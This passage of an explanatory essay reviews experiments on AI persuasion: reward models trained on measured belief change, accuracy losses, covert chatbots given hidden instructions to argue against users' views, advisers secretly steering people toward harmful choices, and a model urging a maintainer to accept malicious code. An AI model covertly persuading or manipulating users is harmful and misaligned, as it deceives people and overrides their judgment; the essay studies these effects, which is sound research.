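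El and Zou call the social media result a gain in engagement, but it measures how often one language model chose the output of another, and no person clicked, replied or came back. They checked the results with people only in the sales task, where participants chose the trained Llama's product description over the original in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). That is good evidence that some of what appeals to a simulated audience also appeals to people. However, participants said which description would make them more likely to buy, not whether they believed its claims.

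## What changes when the reward is measured belief change?

El and Zou rewarded models for messages that an audience preferred, and Chai rewarded its chatbot for getting a reply. A developer can reward belief change in much the same way, but has to ask people what they think before and after a conversation. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that measured belief change this way on a large scale. They collected 76,977 responses from about 42,000 British adults, who talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models argued for an assigned position and had instructions not to reveal that aim. Participants rated the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

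### Training on survey answers

The researchers used about 56,000 of the conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a person's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. In later experiments, the model picked each of the chatbot's replies from at least 12 candidates, much as Chai's reward model did.

The reward model added 2.3 percentage points to an average effect of 7.3 for two open Llama models, a gain of about a third. It added only 0.6 points to 9.8 for commercial models such as GPT-4.5. The 51% gain cited in the paper's summary is the maximum from this kind of training. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no detectable effect.

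Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models gained less because their candidate replies were more alike. In the selection formula, this corresponds to a smaller σ, which leaves less to gain from picking the best one. The reward model also chose only among replies written under the same instructions, so it might achieve more if it could choose between different strategies.

A developer can also make a model more persuasive without a persuasion reward. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The difference apparently came from further training. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its methods, so it is unclear whether users' approval played any part.

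### Facts and warmth

The researchers also varied the instructions they gave a model on how to argue. Instructing it to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a model given only the basic instruction to be as persuasive as it could. Instructing the model to draw out the person's views and validate their feelings before arguing worked less well than the basic instruction.

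Information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, predicted much of the difference. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change. Density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

The number of claims doesn't fully explain what the reward model learned. With the Llama models, the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3-point gain. The rest may have come from choosing better claims or putting them more clearly.

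Selecting for replies kept Chai's users talking, selecting for hearts made Meta's chatbot effusive, and selecting for approval probably made ChatGPT too agreeable, while selecting for belief change favored factual argument. These results come from separate studies with different models, users and tasks. Chai's users were chatting with fictional characters for fun, whereas the British participants in the belief-change research were paid to discuss policy. A cleaner test would be to train copies of one model on each reward, try them with the same users and topics, and measure both how much users reply and how much their beliefs change.

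*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence on the quantity of information. The researchers matched AI models against several kinds of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. Letting the debaters practice against the AI and study what it would have written narrowed the gap but did not close it.

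The researchers then slowed the models to the debaters' pace, about 55 words every 92 seconds instead of nearly 300 words almost instantly. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to +1.6). Slowing the models also changed the length and timing of their messages, so this doesn't isolate the effect of information. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

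The slowed models were 4.2 points less persuasive than the full-speed ones, but their conversations lasted almost as long, at 6.4 turns compared with 6.5. A reward for the number of replies would therefore have barely favored the more persuasive version. People enjoyed the full-speed version more, by 6.4 points on a 100-point scale, so a reward for enjoyment would have favored it. They also felt better understood by it. So people can like a chatbot that gives them a great many facts, at least when they are paid to talk to it.

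### The cost in accuracy

A reward for belief change doesn't depend on whether the model's claims are accurate. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. Several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Opinion change | Share of claims rated accurate |
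|---|---|---|
| Reward model for belief change (Llama) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (Llama) | No detectable change | +4.9 points |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Instruction to invent evidence, compared with the instruction to supply it (Llama) | No detectable change | −2.5 points |

The reward model itself reduced accuracy only slightly. The instruction to supply facts reduced it much more with some models, lowering the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

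The combinations of model, training and instructions that the researchers expected to be most persuasive had an average effect of 15.9 points. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation therefore rose from about one to nearly seven.

Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than what persuades people. Telling a model to invent evidence didn't make it more persuasive, and conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims.

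If so, a developer might be able to require accuracy without losing much persuasion, at least when the position is true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued for or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. With an added instruction to use only accurate arguments, the increase fell to 4.6 points, while the decrease was still about 11. The increase was smaller partly because in some conversations the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed.

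A model can mislead with accurate claims by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would explain them. Without the accuracy instruction, belief in the conspiracy theory rose by about 11 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

### What remains months later

The reward model was trained on opinions that people gave minutes after a conversation, so its target is only a proxy for durable belief change, though a much closer one than clicks or replies.

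In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed some participants again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. This follow-up covered only ordinary GPT-4o, so nobody knows whether the reward model's additional effect would have lasted.

The follow-up also shows that immediate measurements can be misleading. Some participants had read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking with it. Right afterwards, the message had moved opinions by 6.1 points and the conversation by 8.8. A month later, the effects were 3.0 points for the message and 3.2 for the conversation. A developer who chose by the immediate scores would have picked the conversation, even though its lasting effect was almost the same as the message's.

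Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the debater study again 5 to 10 months later. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI models kept an advantage of 1.5 points. A developer could train on follow-up answers like these, but would have to wait months for each batch and would have no follow-up data from people who didn't return.

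### From opinions to donations and signatures

The same study tested whether AI's advantage extends to persuading people to give money. In text conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers tried to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

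Claude was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. Facts about an issue may be less useful for getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment.

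These correlations are imprecise because there are so few conditions. The method used for the Lincoln Project ads gives 95% intervals of about −0.47 to +0.55 and −0.60 to +0.79. The ranking of the strategies is more informative. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures, adding 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

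This conflicts with the review of 317 studies, which found that messages' relative effectiveness was similar for attitudes, intentions and behavior. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mostly from people who already did, which may explain the difference. A system rewarded for belief change would concentrate on the first group, so a campaign that wants signatures would do better to reward signatures.

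### Training against a simulated listener

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used a language model as the listener because surveying tens of thousands of people is expensive. The listener gave its position on a claim before and after reading the persuader's message. The persuader, a small Llama model, received a reward when the listener's position moved toward the claim.

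The design draws on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory about influencing a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal. Suppose a resident gives a 30% chance that a congestion charge would shorten journeys, and will support it if that chance reaches 50%. A campaign commits to a test that always gives a favorable result if the charge works, and gives one 3/7 of the time if it doesn't. After a favorable result, the resident's belief should be

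0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

That is just enough to win support. Favorable results occur 60% of the time, so the campaign wins support twice as often as the charge works, without lying about any result.

The resident's average belief is still 30% (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0%) because the resident knows how the campaign designed the test and takes that into account. People in the British experiments weren't told what the chatbot was trying to do, so they had less reason to discount one-sided evidence.

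After training, the small model was significantly more persuasive and performed about as well as much larger ones. Its gains carried over to other listener models, so trial-and-error training can find ways to persuade a simulated listener that don't depend entirely on one model's quirks. But success with simulated listeners can't establish that these methods would persuade people, because language models learn from much of the same text and may share weaknesses that people don't have.

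In the study, 45 people reviewed 149 conversations and generally found the listener's changes of opinion reasonable in direction and size. But a reasonable response isn't necessarily how a person would respond, and the researchers didn't measure whether the reviewers changed their own minds. The persuader in those conversations was also a different model, DeepSeek-R1. The reward model in the 2025 British experiments has a stronger basis, because researchers trained it on people's answers and then tested it on other people.

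### Do users' ratings show that a chatbot influenced them?

A company that never surveys users' beliefs may still collect ratings, and might expect users to give low ratings to a chatbot that was steering them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people made hypothetical choices about purchases or personal problems with help from an AI adviser. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones. Some advisers tried to help, while others had a hidden goal of steering people toward a harmful option.

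With personal problems, about 42% of choices shifted to a harmful option after advice from a manipulative adviser, compared with 13% after advice from a neutral one. Yet between 76% and 87% of people called the manipulative advisers helpful, depending on the adviser and the type of choice. For the neutral adviser, the figure was 87% or 98%, depending on the type of choice. At most 29% of any group mentioned signs of hidden influence, but participants weren't asked about this, so others may have noticed and not mentioned it.

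Ratings could even favor the manipulation that is harder to notice. Two manipulative advisers had a hidden goal, and one of them also had a list of psychological tactics. They were about equally good at steering purchases, but 79% of people called the adviser with the list helpful, compared with 87% for the other. More people also noticed the influence of the adviser with the list. Each group had about 38 people, so the difference in helpfulness is three people and could easily be chance.

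People may also prefer the chatbot that misleads them. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed changed belief in a conspiracy theory by similar amounts whether it argued for or against the theory. When it argued for the theories, 26.5% of its claims were false, compared with 11.8% when it argued against them.

| Rating | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
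|---|---|---|
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Adversarial to collaborative (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Increase in trust in AI (1 to 7 scale) | 0.52 | 0.37 |

People found the two versions similarly unbiased. The results were much the same in the second experiment, which used ordinary GPT-4o. Participants had chosen theories they found somewhat plausible, so the version that argued for a theory partly agreed with them, which may be why it seemed more collaborative. Training on these ratings would favor the version that promoted conspiracy theories.

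People's public posts may not reveal the change either. In another of the experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 23 points. The proportion of people who said they would share a post supporting their theory rose by only 9 points, which could have been due to chance. People may be more cautious about what they share than about what they believe.

In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's ratings of how much they had learned did track persuasion. Across the 15 combinations, the average rating had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect on support for the petition, but its correlation with the effect on signing was −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero. This analysis compares versions of a chatbot rather than people, as O'Keefe recommends.

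But feeling informed is a poor guide to accuracy. In the study with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A developer who rewarded a chatbot for making people feel informed could therefore end up training it to change opinions whether or not its claims were true.

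## Does persuasion survive when people can ignore it or leave?

In the experiments that measured belief change, researchers paid people to discuss an assigned issue, so the chatbot always had a listener and a reason to bring the issue up. People who use a chatbot for their own purposes choose the topic, and they can skim past a remark that doesn't interest them or switch to a competing chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion under conditions much closer to this kind of use.

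### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

The researchers built a chatbot platform that resembled ChatGPT, with web search, voice input and a phone app. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and about 4,400 joined. Participants used the platform for about four weeks before the main experiment so that it would feel familiar. During those weeks, their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

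The topic was universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular cash payments to everyone with no conditions attached. Velez and colleagues chose it to give persuasion a good chance. Few Americans have settled views on UBI, politicians from both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and any conversation about work or money offers an opening. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups:

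- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of UBI. It was to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally.
- Another 1,106 people had the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The remaining 632 also had the unmodified chatbot, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Everyone else chatted about autumn.

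| | Covert, eight weeks | Open, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes toward UBI | +0.034 SD | +0.36 SD |
| Support for $1,500 a month, treated as a vote | +1 point | +21 points |
| Typical length of the passages naming UBI, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Seemed to be trying to persuade | +0.13 SD | +1.55 SD |
| Seemed biased | +0.12 SD | +1.28 SD |

Positive numbers in the first two rows mean movement toward the chatbot's side. The covert effect on attitudes only just passed its preregistered test (95% interval from about zero to 0.069 SD). The one-point effect on support for the payment is indistinguishable from zero. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect built up over time.

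### Few openings, and little movement

The covert chatbot had trouble both reaching people with its message and getting them to accept it. UBI came up in about 3.4% of its conversations. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home screen. Even so, 40% of the covert group never encountered UBI.

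Most political topics would have offered even fewer chances to persuade users. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%. Only 0.7% concerned the midterm elections, which were a few weeks away when the experiment ended.

People who heard the chatbot's arguments changed their views only slightly. Among those who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised by 51 percentage points the share who had heard the chatbot argue its assigned side. If the instruction affected only people who heard an argument, its effect on them was 0.034 SD ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 SD.

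If a covert argument had been as persuasive as the open conversation, reaching half the group would have produced an average effect of about 0.18 SD, but the actual effect was about a fifth of that. So having too few chances to raise the topic cut persuasion roughly in half, and weaker arguments cut it by a further factor of five. The arguments were weak partly by design, since a chatbot meant to go unnoticed can't write 200 words about UBI when someone asks about a job application.

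The researchers replayed people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. In the covert group, the third with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect on their attitudes was no larger.

The comparison with the open conversation also exaggerates the gap, because people gave their opinions immediately after that conversation, whereas a covert remark might have come weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations offered an opening to mention UBI within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of hearing the arguments was 0.14 SD. This group was self-selected, so the estimate is only suggestive. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so we don't know how much of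 the open conversation's effect lasted. If about 40% remained, as in the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, the lasting effect would be 0.14 SD, still four times the average covert effect.

An earlier test on the same platform suggests that hidden instructions can work better when people are sure to discuss the topic. The researchers paid participants to talk with a chatbot about social media. The chatbot argued to half of them that social media benefits mental health and gave the rest a balanced account. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 SD that week and by 0.10 SD three weeks later. The difference was between 0.06 and 0.08 SD over the next several weeks, and was no longer detectable after nine weeks. The guaranteed topic wasn't the only reason for the larger effect, because the chatbot could also argue its case at length in this test.

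### What arguing cost in goodwill

Participants noticed even the restrained version. Compared with people who had the unmodified chatbot, the covert group was less willing to keep using the platform and less willing to recommend it to a friend, by 0.113 SD in each case. If only those who heard the arguments reacted, their willingness to continue fell by about 0.22 SD, three times the shift in their views on UBI. This suggests that covert persuasion can reduce goodwill toward a chatbot even when it barely changes opinions, though a standard deviation of willingness isn't worth the same to a company as a standard deviation of opinion.

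The covert group sent 4.0 fewer messages per person over the eight weeks, but the 95% interval ran from 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more, so there was no clear drop in messages. This is a weak test, because the researchers paid participants $4 for every week in which they held at least ten conversations. The covert group averaged about eight conversations a week, so many people were probably using the chatbot partly for the money, and some may have kept using it after they tired of it.

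The survey answers are limited because they record intentions to return rather than actual returns. Knowing they might encounter persuasive material may also have made participants more suspicious than ordinary users. A better test would stop the payments and count who was still using each version a month later, as Chai did with its reward models.

Velez and colleagues also used a reward model, trained by other developers on human preference data, to estimate which replies users would prefer. They took 437 conversations in which the covert chatbot had raised UBI in its first reply, then gave a model the same opening messages and the instruction for open persuasion. The reward model scored the covert replies 0.41 SD higher on average than the open ones.

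The openly persuasive chatbot didn't always bring up UBI. When it did, the covert reply's advantage grew to 0.76 SD, and when it didn't, there was no detectable difference. A developer who picked replies with this reward model would therefore tend to remove open persuasion. However, none of these users had mentioned UBI, so the low scores may reflect a penalty for going off topic as much as one for disagreeing.

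Ratings of the open conversation in the final survey fit that interpretation. It scored 0.45 SD worse than the chat about autumn on a combination of seven ratings. But two of these, whether the chatbot seemed biased and whether it seemed to be trying to persuade, accounted for so much of the difference that the other five can have been at most 0.07 SD worse on average. Those five included whether people had learned something and whether they wanted to talk with the chatbot again. People evidently recognized that the chatbot was arguing with them but didn't judge the conversation much worse in other respects, although the average could hide changes in opposite directions.

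### Is there any AI persuasion outside experiments?

Attention is also the main obstacle in two essays published in the three months before Velez and colleagues' results. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, asks whether the persuasion measured in studies translates to the real world and answers with a flat "no."

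Tadepalli's most direct evidence comes from the 2026 midterms, when some campaigns used chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems that work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording voters' concerns and sometimes trying to change their minds. According to Tadepalli, one campaign got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

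For 100,000 voters, that means 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations. Even if each long conversation had the same 21-point effect as the open one on UBI, the campaign would win over only about 35 to 70 people, and some of them would later change back.

That is a small number, but older methods also reach few people and change few minds. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. If that is right, scarce attention limits how many people a chatbot can persuade, but the chatbot is still no worse an investment than the alternatives. The estimate depends on effects measured in a survey experiment, though, and people who answer a campaign's text may respond differently.

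The rest of Tadepalli's evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, then lost badly and did about four points worse in key races than the polls had predicted. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether they would have lost by more without the ads. A four-point polling error could also easily hide a one-point effect, which even the randomized Florida ad experiment was too small to detect. And the failure of AI-generated ads is only weak evidence about whether conversation can persuade people.

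Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. That is good evidence that they failed to find an audience, but it doesn't show how readers would have responded if the operations had reached them. The operations also date from 2024 or earlier, before the models that out-argued champion debaters.

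Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, is more cautious, concluding that AI "(probably)" doesn't outperform professionals outside the lab and that its current abilities are surprisingly hard to know. Some uses of persuasion also wouldn't show up in election results. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions reports of extremist groups using AI to expand recruitment. It also describes a cybersecurity test in which a model tried to talk the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The institute acknowledges that such cases don't show how effective AI persuasion is, but a 1.7% response rate isn't an obstacle when only one particular person needs to agree.

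Tadepalli limits the question to political and social media messages, which excludes cases such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations. Even within those limits, "no" is too strong an answer. Velez and colleagues found a covert effect that was probably above zero, and they note that an effect of that size could matter in a close election. The evidence better supports the claim that persuasion is much weaker in ordinary use than in assigned conversations.

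### Rewarding a chatbot for both

If persuasive chatbots lack users' attention, a developer could try to get it by adding an engagement reward. Meta's chatbot already had a weighted sum of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. A developer could combine predicted belief change and predicted retention in the same way. The engagement reward would favor replies that keep people coming back, and the persuasion reward would favor replies that change their beliefs. Such a system might change more minds than one with either reward alone.

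Some evidence suggests people would tolerate persuasion by an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that took the opposite side. Those who believed they were talking with an AI argued back less and were persuaded more than those who believed they were talking with a person. They saw little point in trying to persuade an AI. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, people trusted AI more after a chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory than after it argued against one.

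In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) adds that the easiest way to persuade someone to act is to find an action that benefits them and show them true evidence of the benefit. People would have good reason to return to a chatbot that did this well. The argument works best for actions such as switching to a cheaper phone plan, where the user and the persuader can both gain. It is less reassuring about beliefs the user opposes for good reasons.

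The opposing argument is that the rewards conflict. A system can only persuade people who stay, but arguing with them may make them leave. The covert group's lower willingness to continue suggests this, as does people's preference for chatbots that agree with them. A system with a strong engagement reward might then learn to stop arguing altogether.

A simple model with invented numbers shows when combining the rewards would help. Suppose a chatbot can argue with a user once a week and does so in a fraction q of weeks. The user's probability of leaving in any given week is 0.02 + 0.08q², so occasional arguments raise it only slightly, but arguing every week raises it from 0.02 to 0.10. The user's expected stay in weeks is 1 divided by that probability.

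| Share of chances taken | Weekly probability of leaving | Expected stay | Expected persuasive conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 50 weeks | 0 |
| A quarter | 2.5% | 40 weeks | 10 |
| Half | 4% | 25 weeks | 12.5 |
| All | 10% | 10 weeks | 10 |

A chatbot rewarded only for how long people stay would never argue, while one rewarded only for persuasion in the current conversation would always argue and would have 10 persuasive conversations before the user left. Suppose instead that the reward is one point for each week the user stays plus k points for each persuasive conversation, and that the chatbot can argue never, at a quarter of its opportunities, at half of them, or always. The best option is never arguing if k is below 1, arguing at a quarter of opportunities if k is between 1 and 6, and arguing at half if k is above 6. In that last case, the combined reward produces 12.5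 persuasive conversations, 25% more than the persuasion reward alone.

The engagement reward helps here because it is a proxy for future chances to persuade. The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues built predicted opinion change within a single conversation, so its scores didn't favor holding back today to keep a listener for next month. A developer could get the same restraint by instead rewarding persuasion over the user's whole stay, but that would take much longer to measure.

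This result depends on two assumptions that the UBI experiment couldn't confirm. One is that the probability of leaving rises slowly at first as the chatbot argues more. If it rose linearly with the amount of arguing (0.02 + 0.08q), the chatbot would get the most persuasive conversations by arguing every time, and an engagement reward could only reduce their number. Velez and colleagues couldn't measure this relationship because they paid people to stay. The other assumption is that each additional conversation persuades as much as the last. In their data, people who had more persuasive conversations didn't change their minds more, so keeping a listener for another six months might add little.

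The conflict also depends on which belief the developer chooses. Velez and colleagues had the chatbot argue against the view of everyone who had one, which is probably the hardest case for retention. If a chatbot instead gave supporters of a policy more reasons to support it, the same reply might earn both the engagement reward and the belief-change reward. A system trained on both could learn to strengthen the views of people who already lean toward the developer's side and to avoid the subject with everyone else. The average opinion would then move toward that side, but few opponents would have changed their minds.

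Researchers could test this by randomly assigning unpaid users to chatbots trained to increase engagement, belief change, both or neither. They would need to survey everyone assigned, including people who quit. If the chatbot that argued most drove away users who disagreed with it, the remaining users would agree with it more than the original group did, even if it had persuaded nobody.
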